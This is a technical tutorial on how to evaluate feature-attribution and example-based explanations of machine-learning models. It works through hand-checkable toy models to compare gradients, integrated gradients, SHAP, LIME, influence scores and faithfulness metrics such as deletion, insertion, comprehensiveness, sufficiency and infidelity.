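# How to evaluate feature-attribution and example-based explanations of machine-learning models

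## Two kinds of explanation and what each claims about a model

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a row of a table, into a label, a probability or a number. Most current models have so many parameters that nobody can follow a prediction by reading them. Explanation methods give people something shorter to look at, which can help them catch a model that relies on the wrong thing. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cite a known case in which a patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. The accuracy figures would look fine, but a list of the inputs that drove each prediction would reveal the fault immediately.

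A feature attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column) a score for its part in a prediction. An example-based explanation consists of whole examples, usually from the training or test data. A doctor might see "blood pressure: 3, age: 1" from a feature attribution and the records of two earlier patients from an example-based explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds a third family, simple stand-in models such as short decision trees. These matter here only because one popular attribution method builds a stand-in model to compute its scores.

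### A model small enough to check by hand

The methods are easier to tell apart on a model where anyone can compute the right answers. Take two features, two coefficients and no intercept,

f(x1, x2) = w·x1 + v·x2,

and five training examples:

| Example | x1 | x2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, which here is (w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + 3(v − 1)². The sum of the two terms in w is smallest halfway between 2 and 4, so w = 3. The last term is zero at v = 1. The query, the input whose prediction needs explaining, is (1, 1), and the model outputs 3 + 1 = 4 for it. No training example has both features equal to 1.

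### Feature attribution

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used its absolute value to map the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. For a deep network, the gradient gives the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network near the image. For the query, the gradients are 3 and 1.

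Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies that rate by the feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. It gives 3 · 1 = 3 and 1 · 1 = 1.

Both scores break down where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the only feature in the model scores nothing. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the query x:

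IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat case, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in f. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With x′ = (0, 0), the query's scores are again 3 and 1, which sum to 4.

The reference x′ supplies the replacement values, that is, what goes in place of a feature that a method or a test "removes". Papers also call it a baseline. It has a large effect on the next method, SHAP, for which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value from game theory:

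φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S)], summed over all sets S of features that leave out i

Here M is the number of features and val(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The formula averages the change in output when feature i is added, over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. If zero replaces an absent feature, val is 0 with no features, 3 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 4 with both. Feature x1 therefore adds 3 whether it comes first (3 − 0) or second (4 − 1), and x2 adds 1 in either order.

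Lundberg and Lee don't replace missing features with zero, but define val(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. For a linear model with independent features, the score is then wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the feature's mean. The means in the training data are 0.4 and 0.6, so the scores are 3 · 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 · 0.4 = 0.4. They sum to 2.2, the gap between the prediction of 4 and the average training prediction of 1.8. However, the features here are not independent, because every training example has exactly one of them at 1. Computing the conditional averages directly, without assuming independence, gives scores of 2.1 and 0.1.

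So one prediction has three pairs of scores, and none contains an error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this can happen even with a simple function. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients give ½ and ½ from the reference (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the reference (1, 0). They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, which seems right. A query therefore has exact scores only once the replacement value is fixed. With zero as the replacement value, the exact scores for the five-example model are 3 and 1.

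The last method, LIME, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. It switches parts of the input off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model g to them by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Each z′ lists which parts of the input are on, z is the corresponding input, π(z) gives more weight to inputs close to the query, and Ω(g) penalises long explanations. When g is linear, its coefficients are the scores. The query's two features have four on/off patterns, with outputs 0, 1, 3 and 4, and g = 3·z′1 + 1·z′2 fits all four perfectly. LIME therefore returns 3 and 1 whatever the weighting, as long as the penalty leaves both features in.

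All five methods can agree here because the model is linear. For f = min(x1, x2), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients credit x1 with the entire change of 1, whereas the Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The methods still share a common form. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) report that eight well-known attribution methods, including all five described here, amount to fitting a simple function to the model near the query. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

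### Explanations made of examples

Example-based explanations present training examples, but for different reasons. An example can appear because it affected the prediction, because it resembles the query, or because it typifies a group.

An influential training example is one whose absence would have changed the prediction. The direct way to find out is to delete it and fit the model again:

| Removed | Remaining squared error | New w | New v | Output for (1, 1) | Contribution |
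|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (w − 4)² + 3(v − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| B | (w − 2)² + 3(v − 1)² | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
| C, D or E | (w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + 2(v − 1)² | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

An example's contribution is the output with the example minus the output without it. Removing A raises the output by 1, so A's contribution is −1. The leave-one-out effect is the change in output on removal, here +1, so it has the same size as the contribution and the opposite sign.

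Each of C, D and E scores zero because the other two are identical to it and keep v at 1 in its absence. Deleting all three would leave nothing in the data to determine v. Zhang and colleagues note that leaving out one example at a time misses such interactions. Data Shapley accounts for them by averaging an example's effect over all subsets of the training data, but an exact calculation has to cover 2ⁿ subsets for n examples.

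Even n retrainings are too many for a large model, so most methods estimate their results. An influence score estimates how the prediction would change if a training example were removed and the model retrained. The best-known estimator, the influence function, starts from the trained model and approximates the shift in its parameters from the gradient of the example's loss and the curvature of the total loss. For A, the gradient at w = 3 is 2(3 − 2) = 2 and the curvature in w is 4, so the formula predicts that w will rise by 2/4 = 0.5, but it actually rises by 1. The estimated contribution is therefore −0.5 instead of the exact −1, because the formula uses the curvature for the full dataset, although removing A halves it.

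An influence claim also has to define the deletion precisely. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) separates three choices: what to perturb, what happens to later data, and which result to measure. In the five-example model, the perturbation removes one row of the dataset, there are no later data, and the result is the output for (1, 1). The second choice matters in a system that gathers its own training data, because a model that never saw some early episode might later collect different data.

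A similar example is a training example that is close to the query under some similarity measure. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) defines the method as finding the training example z with the largest R(query, z), where R may be a negative squared distance, a cosine or a dot product. One can apply R to the raw inputs, the network's internal activations or the gradients of the loss. Which training examples are closest to the query (1, 1) depends on these choices. All five are equally far from it by distance between inputs, but by distance between outputs, A and B (output 3) are nearer to the query (output 4) than C, D and E (output 1) are. A and B have the same input, so a measure that uses only the inputs, or the model's response to them, cannot distinguish the two, although their contributions are −1 and +1.

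A prototype is an example chosen to represent a class or a group of predictions, and it needs no query. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a network on rotated handwritten digits and had three selection algorithms, K-medoids, MMD-critic and ProtoDash, pick six prototypes for each digit. The K-medoids picks for the digit 4 suggest that a 4 has an open top and a fairly thin stroke. The other algorithms' picks include 4s in quite different styles, one with a closed top. In the five-example model, C can serve as the prototype for the inputs with output 1, and A or B for the inputs with output 3.

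A counterfactual example is an input with a different prediction from the query's. An algorithm usually generates it by altering the query until the prediction changes. For example, setting x1 to 0 turns the query into (0, 1) and changes the output from 4 to 1. Although counterfactuals are presented as examples, they show how the trained model responds to another input, which makes them closer to feature attribution than to the three kinds above.

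### Claims that could be false

Zhang and colleagues argue that feature attribution and data attribution (their name for scoring training examples) differ mainly in perspective and hardly in technique. Blanking out a patch of an image corresponds to leaving out a training example, SHAP to Data Shapley, and LIME to datamodels, which fit a linear function from subsets of the training data to the model's output. But methods with the same mathematics can support different claims. Hanawa and colleagues, for example, include the influence function among their candidate measures of similarity, so the same number can support the claim that a training example mattered or that it resembles the input being explained. An evaluator has to state the claim explicitly to know what would count as evidence for it.

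| Explanation | Claim | In the five-example model | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature score | The trained model, left as it is, responds this strongly to this feature of the input | Set x1 to 0 and the output for the query falls by 3 | The output falls by some other amount |
| Influence score | A model retrained without this example would give an output that differs by this much | Leave out A, fit again, and the output for the query rises by 1 | The refitted model's output differs by some other amount |
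| Similar example | The model treats the query and this example alike | The output for A is closer to the query's output than the output for C is | The model handles the two cases differently |
| Prototype | This example stands for its group | C stands for the inputs with output 1 | The group has many members unlike the example |

The first two rows contain definite numbers, but the last two rely on the words "alike" and "stands for", and no observation can contradict those claims until someone chooses a measure for each word. Computing similarity from raw inputs is a worse problem, because the claim is about the model and the computation doesn't use it.

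The first row is also a simplification. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, while integrated gradients and SHAP divide a total among the features. In the x1·x2 case, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, yet with reference (0, 0) both methods score x1 at ½ because they split the joint effect between the two features. Shapley regression values, an older technique that Lundberg and Lee count among SHAP's predecessors, require training a new model for every subset of the features, so they describe the training procedure rather than a fixed model. They are also 3 and 1 in the five-example model, because the two features never occur together in its training data.

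### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Someone who expects x2 to dominate would find scores of 1 for x1 and 3 for x2 more plausible than 3 and 1, but they would be wrong about the model. The usual standard for attribution methods, set by Ribeiro and colleagues, is local faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the query, even if it fails elsewhere.

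Their newsgroup experiment shows how an explanation can be faithful to a model without being convincing to people. A classifier sorted posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. These words are unconvincing reasons for classifying a post as atheist, but the explanation is probably faithful because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A classifier could easily have learned to use it. A reviewer who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed important evidence that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject.

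Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report by Cunningham and colleagues in which people were more confident in predictions that came with similar cases than in predictions that came with contributing features. This finding concerns plausibility. A photograph of another cat makes the label "cat" easier to accept even if a program picked the photograph by comparing raw pixels, without ever running the model.

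## Testing feature scores by changing the input

Anyone who can run a trained model can check a feature score by changing the feature and seeing how the output changes. An input-removal test ranks the features by score, removes some of them from the query by replacing their values, runs the unchanged model on the result, and summarises how much the output changed. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of the class predicted for the full input. That class stays fixed throughout the test, even if another becomes more probable.

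The many versions of this test differ in which features they remove and in what counts as a good result, so two versions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two widely used tests of heatmaps for image classifiers in *RISE*. They wanted a measure that didn't rely on human judgment, because people cannot tell whether a heatmap shows what the network used. Deletion removes pixels from the image, highest score first, and tracks the class probability. If the scores are right, the probability drops early and the area under its curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so the probability should rise early and the area should be large.

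Let s be the output, d the number of features and Tᵢ the set of the i highest-ranked features. Then

Deletion = (1/d) · Σ s(x without Tᵢ), for i = 1 to d

Insertion = (1/d) · Σ s(x with only Tᵢ), for i = 1 to d

In the five-example model, the output for the query (1, 1) is 4. With zero as the replacement value, the exact scores are 3 for x1 and 1 for x2. Dividing the outputs by 4 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting x1 and then x2 lowers the output to 0.25 and then 0, an average of 0.125. Inserting x1 and then x2 raises it to 0.75 and then 1, an average of 0.875. The opposite ranking does worse on both tests, averaging 0.375 for deletion and 0.625 for insertion.

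These formulas use only the order of the scores. SHAP's two pairs of scores for this query (1.8 and 0.4, or 2.1 and 0.1) both put x1 first, so they get the same deletion and insertion results as the scores 3 and 1. Evaluating the sizes of the scores requires a different test.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines deletion as removing the least important features first and recording the change in output. Deletion then passes through the same partial inputs as insertion, so with the same replacement values the two areas add up to 1, apart from the end points. *RISE* deletes the most important features first. In that version, the areas add up to 1 for an additive model such as the five-example one, but not in general. For example, if f = x1·x2 at (1, 1) and the replacements are zeros, insertion gives 0 and then 1, an average of 0.5, while deletion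 gives 0 both times, so the areas add up to 0.5. Running both tests is therefore worthwhile when features interact.

When features interact, there may also be no ranking that is best at every point of the curve. For f = max(x1, 2·x2·x3) at (1, 1, 1), the best single feature to keep is x1, but the best pair is x2 and x3, and a ranking that starts with x1 can't have x2 and x3 as its first two features. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the largest insertion area picks the best set of every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one.

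Computing the full curve for an image takes one model run per pixel, so in practice people evaluate only some of the points. Møller and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. For outputs between 0 and 1, about 185 randomly chosen points put the estimate within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability, however many pixels there are. They use this result to train a network, Ra-NEM, whose heatmaps maximise the insertion area directly. A high insertion score for Ra-NEM therefore shows mainly that the training worked, and its scores on other measures are more informative. Møller and colleagues report good results on those measures, including a randomisation test, which checks that a heatmap changes when random weights replace the trained ones.

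### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual tests remove a chosen set of words in one go. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of language datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. Such a snippet, or any set of words offered as the reason for a prediction, is called a rationale. Comparing a model's rationale with the human one measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two other measures, where R is the rationale:

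Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its words greatly weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, meaning that its words support the prediction by themselves. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a fully sufficient rationale scores 0.

To apply these measures to feature scores, the evaluator turns the scores into a rationale by taking the k highest-scoring words. The result depends on k, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how pruning attention layers from a language model affects explanations. It uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words, with scores from LIME and a sampling version of SHAP.

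Some newer variants drop the fixed percentage and use each word's score as the probability of keeping it, so that the whole list of scores counts. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that without a fixed percentage, a method can do well simply by giving every word a high score. On film reviews, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better. They scored higher than integrated gradients, which kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

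Their correction raises each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words, and repeats the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this change, random scores had the worst average sufficiency over five datasets, both for Llama and for a second model, Mistral 7B. But on the soft version of comprehensiveness, at least two established methods still averaged below random on each model. When random scores beat an established method, either the method is bad or the metric is flawed, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. Every input-removal test should therefore include a random ranking, so that readers can at least see when this happens.

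The same experiment shows that a method can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, came first of nine on comprehensiveness but seventh on sufficiency on both models. They attribute this to the method covering the relevant words broadly but ordering the top-ranked words less precisely.

### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, defined it as the average squared error of a prediction that the scores make possible. Draw a random perturbation I, subtract it from the input, and compare the change that the scores φ imply with the change that occurs:

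Infidelity = E[(Σ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the test on the five-example model sets one of the two features to zero, each with probability ½. The scores 3 and 1 predict the change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. SHAP's scores of 1.8 and 0.4 are off by 1.2 and 0.6. Squaring and averaging these errors gives an infidelity of (1.44 + 0.36)/2 = 0.9.

But this comparison is unfair to SHAP. The term φᵢIᵢ makes sense only if φᵢ is a rate, meaning the change in output per unit of input, whereas 1.8 is the total effect of moving x1 from its mean of 0.4 to its actual value of 1. Dividing each score by its distance (1.8 by 0.6, and 0.4 by 0.4) gives 3 and 1 again, and the infidelity falls to 0. Integrated gradients need the same conversion, which is easy to miss because totals and rates are equal when inputs are made up of zeros and ones and the reference is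 zero.

The choice of perturbation has a larger effect. For any given distribution of I, the scores with the lowest infidelity are

φ* = E[I·Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))],

which is the least-squares slope of the output change on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing attribution methods are optimal in this sense for some particular perturbation. An evaluator who picks the perturbation may therefore be picking the winner.

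Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which is almost flat at x = 1. The gradient there is 0.034, while integrated gradients from zero give 0.993. If the perturbation always sets x to zero, the output falls by 0.993, which matches the integrated-gradients score and is far more than the gradient predicts. If the perturbation lowers x by only 0.01, the output changes by about 0.0003. The gradient predicts this correctly, but the score of 0.993 predicts a change of 0.0099, nearly thirty times too large. Both scores are accurate descriptions of the model, but the gradient describes small changes to x and integrated gradients describe its complete removal.

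Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity. They found that averaging scores over nearby inputs lowers sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase infidelity.

### Importance as the cost of not knowing a feature

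Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez start from another idea of importance. A feature matters, they argue, to the extent that the prediction would be wrong if its value were unknown. To measure this, they hold the other features fixed, draw feature i at random and average the loss:

eᵢ = E[loss(f(x), f(x with feature i drawn at random))]

Some critics object that infidelity depends on baselines, which they consider unnecessary in general. But a random draw is also a replacement value, and the evaluator has to choose its distribution, including whether it should depend on the other features.

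Four metrics follow, with aᵢ for the score of feature i:

- Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between the absolute scores |aᵢ| and the expected losses eᵢ, that is, the ordinary correlation between their ranks. The best value is 1.
- Non-sensitivity counts the features that have a score of zero although the model depends on them, plus those that have a non-zero score although it doesn't. The best value is 0.
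- Complexity is the number of non-zero scores.
- Effective complexity is the smallest k for which fixing the k top-ranked features, and drawing all the others at random, keeps the expected loss below a tolerance ε.

Complexity and effective complexity mainly measure how simple an explanation is. Effective complexity is also similar to sufficiency, but it counts the features needed to reach a fixed loss instead of measuring the loss for a fixed number of features.

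Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the metrics on a function simple enough to check by hand,

f = (2/3)·exp(x0 + x1) − x3·sin(x2) + x2,

with six inputs between 0 and 1, two of which (x4 and x5) have no effect. The query is (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86). With squared loss, uniform random draws and zero as the reference for integrated gradients, the values are:

| Feature | Value | Expected loss | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
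|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.24 | 0.513 | 1.370 | 0.329 | 0.234 |
| x1 | 0.48 | 0.181 | 1.370 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| x2 | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.304 |
| x3 | 0.99 | 0.091 | −0.531 | −0.526 | −0.270 |
| x4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x5 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For monotonicity, only the ranks matter. From the smallest value to the largest, the expected losses of x0 to x5 have ranks 6, 5, 3, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, where the two zeros share a rank. The absolute integrated gradients have ranks 3, 6, 5, 4, 1.5 and 1.5. Subtract the average rank of 3.5 from every entry. The products of the paired deviations then sum to 10 and the squares in each list sum to 17, so the correlation is 10/17 = 0.59. Gradient times input gets 14/17 = 0.82. The plain gradient, with a tie at the top, gets 16.5/√(17 · 16.5) = 0.99. These are the figures that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez published:

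| Method | Monotonicity | Non-sensitivity | Complexity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Random scores | 0.12 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The effective complexity is 3 for the gradient and gradient times input, and 4 for integrated gradients. The first two methods both have x0, x1 and x3 as their top three features. With those fixed, x2 is the only remaining feature that matters, and the expected loss is 0.002. The top three for integrated gradients are x1, x2 and x3. Fixing those leaves x0 free and gives an expected loss of 0.513, so a fourth feature has to be fixed. Any tolerance between 0.003 and 0.1 gives the same counts.

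Integrated gradients rank last of the three real methods, although their scores contain no error. The scores sum to 0.737, which is exactly f(x) − f(0), as completeness requires. The metric and the method define importance differently, so Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez go too far when they call the low rank of x0 incorrect and unfaithful.

Integrated gradients give x0 a small share because it moves only from 0 to 0.24 on the path from the reference to the query. But the expected loss covers every value x0 might have had. At x0 = 1, the exponential term would be 2.93 instead of 1.37, so an unknown x0 could make the prediction badly wrong.

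The opposite happens with x2. Early on the path, x3 is still close to zero and increasing x2 raises the output by almost the same amount, so x2 gets a score of 0.304. At the query, x3 is 0.99 and the two terms containing x2 nearly cancel, so their sum stays between 0 and 0.17 whatever the value of x2.

A third definition measures a feature's importance by the absolute change in output when that feature alone is set to zero. For x0 to x3 the changes are 0.292, 0.522, 0.034 and 0.526. The rank correlation with these changes is 0.94 for gradient times input, 0.81 for the gradient and 0.71 for integrated gradients. Gradient times input now ranks first for the first time, and the gradient no longer does, although the function, the query and the scores are the same as before.

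### A news item and a medieval Bible

The gradient did not keep its near-perfect monotonicity on a real model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a convolutional network to sort news excerpts by topic, with 89% accuracy, and explained its prediction for one excerpt. Each method gave non-zero scores to 25 words.

| Method | Monotonicity | Effective complexity | Same class after replacing the other words |
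|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 17 words | 77% |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 13 words | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 words | 76% |

In a separate check, reported in the last column, they kept the number of top-ranked words given by each method's effective complexity, replaced the rest with random words from the corpus, and counted how often the network still chose the same topic. Keeping the six top-ranked words from integrated gradients, among them "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching", preserved the prediction about as well as keeping seventeen from the gradient.

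Integrated gradients found a small group of words that was enough for the prediction, but its scores for individual words had little to do with how much each one mattered alone. It is the best choice here for an evaluator who wants a short list of decisive words. None of the methods is a good choice for measuring how much each word mattered, since even the best monotonicity is only 0.35. This excerpt shows that a method can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other, but a single excerpt can't show which method is better on news text in general.

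The other experiment concerns LIME, which has a built-in quality measure called R². This is the share of the variation in the explained model's outputs that LIME's linear model reproduces. A high R² does not necessarily mean that the explanation is faithful.

To test this, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used a model that anyone can read. They trained a decision tree, at most five levels deep, to tell apart the twelve copyists of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, from ten measurements such as margins and the distance between columns. The tree was right only 60% of the time. That did no harm to the experiment, because the question was whether LIME could recover the tree's rules and not whether the rules were any good. For one page that the tree wrongly assigned to copyist 7, they ran LIME on three versions of the features:

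| Features given to LIME | Result compared with the tree's rules | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | The features in the rules rank at the top, with the right signs | 0.13 |
| Three random features set to −10 | Wrong, especially the signs | 0.39 |
| Measurements grouped into ranges | Closer to the rules than the random version | 0.09 |

The worst explanation had by far the highest R². One of the three overwritten features was the distance between columns, which the tree needs to recognise copyist 7, so LIME could not describe its role correctly. R² only measures how well the linear model fits the outputs that LIME collected, so it can be high even if the features are wrong.

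Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez had hoped to catch such problems with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, but it also failed to detect this one. The damaged features carried slightly more information about the tree's predictions than the originals did (0.51 against 0.49), because the damage was mild on average, though it happened to be severe for this page. An evaluation of LIME therefore has to report which features it used, and should rely on R² only alongside a test on the model itself.

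### Why the metrics disagree

The results so far might suggest that some of the metrics are defective and that better ones would agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most of the disagreement has another source. They split a faithfulness metric into three parts: the comparisons (which altered inputs the test uses), the assessment (which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how the test combines the results into one number). They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, each time preserving exactly how the original ranks explanations. In these terms, the main metrics look like this:

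| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Small squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | Actual change paired with the set's summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large drop in output | One comparison |
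| Deletion | Top features removed, at many set sizes | Low output | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Small drop in output | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored, at many set sizes | High output | Average |

The tests in the first two rows check whether the scores are right, those in the next two check whether the prediction depends on the top features, and those in the last two check whether those features alone are enough for the prediction. Monotonicity is not among the eight, but it has the same parts: random draws for one feature at a time, absolute scores paired with expected losses, and a rank correlation.

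Shanklin and colleagues then prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove this with a small example, a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Switching off features 1 and 2 together leaves an output of 6, and switching off 3 and 4 together leaves an output of 1.

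Explanation P gives four features scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and explanation Q gives them scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3. When the test removes one feature at a time, P's scores exactly match the falls in output, so its infidelity is 0. Q's scores are all wrong, and its infidelity is (100 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 28. For comprehensiveness, the test removes the two features that each explanation scores highest. Removing P's top two, features 1 and 2, lowers the output by 14. Removing Q's top two, features 3 and 4, lowers it by 19. Because a larger fall counts as better, Q does better than P on comprehensiveness.

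This happens because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one barely changes the output as long as the other remains, but removing both lowers it sharply. No test that removes one feature at a time can detect this. The effect doesn't depend on an unusual model, since removing a feature never raises the output in this one.

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and some depended heavily on undocumented settings. Noise and poor documentation surely explain part of the disagreement, but they can't explain the four-feature case, where every quantity is exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but leaves open what the explanation claims. The same list of words can mean "the prediction depends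 on these", which comprehensiveness tests, or "these are enough for the prediction", which sufficiency tests.

Shanklin and colleagues have a weaker case against the other possibility, that researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They left out tests that retrain the model or intervene inside it, so all eight metrics compare the outputs of a fixed model on different inputs. Given that selection, it is to be expected that the metrics share one standard of accuracy.

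Evaluators therefore have to choose a metric according to how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case where that choice affects people. American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries.

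Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't list it. Testing one factor at a time would fix this problem, but it fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one factor then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

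One of the rules' official examples compares applicants with those who only just passed, which favours using a reference profile close to the approval threshold rather than an ideal customer. The rules don't specify how to divide an effect that two factors produce together, so a lender that uses Shapley values for its notices has to justify that choice separately.

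## Keeping artefacts out of feature-removal tests

Even a metric that suits the purpose of an explanation can mislead if the test itself affects the model's behaviour. In input-removal tests, evaluators attribute any change in output to the missing features. But a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

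### Inputs unlike the training data

Add to the five-example data a third feature, x3, that equals 1 in every row, like a border pixel that is white in every photograph. The model

F = 3·x1 + x2 + 10·(x3 − 1)

gives the same outputs as before on all the training examples, because the last term is zero whenever x3 is 1. For the query, now (1, 1, 1), the output is again 4. Setting x3 to zero lowers it by 10, more than three times the drop for x1, so x3 looks like the most important feature. Yet x3 never distinguished one training example from another. The data don't even determine its coefficient, since any number in place of 10 would fit equally well.

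The drop of 10 is a fact about F, but it doesn't show that F uses x3 to tell real cases apart. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Hase and colleagues that a network's output for such unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to describe.

Common replacement values cause this problem in real networks. Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, images filled entirely with a replacement value, and it confidently assigned most of them to a class. A grey or black patch that looks empty to a person can therefore still affect the network's prediction.

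### How the replacement value changes the ranking

The replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, the model f = 3·x1 + x2 outputs 1.6 for the input (0.2, 1). The gradient ranks x1 first (3 against 1), while gradient times input ranks x2 first (1 against 0.6).

If the test replaces deleted features with zero, deleting x2 first gives outputs of 0.6 and then 0, while deleting x1 first gives 1 and then 0. Lower outputs are better, so gradient times input, which ranks x2 first, scores better than the gradient, which ranks x1 first. If the test instead lowers each deleted feature by a random amount between 0 and 1, deleting x2 first gives average outputs of 1.1 and then −0.4, while deleting x1 first gives 0.1 and then −0.4, so the gradient scores better.

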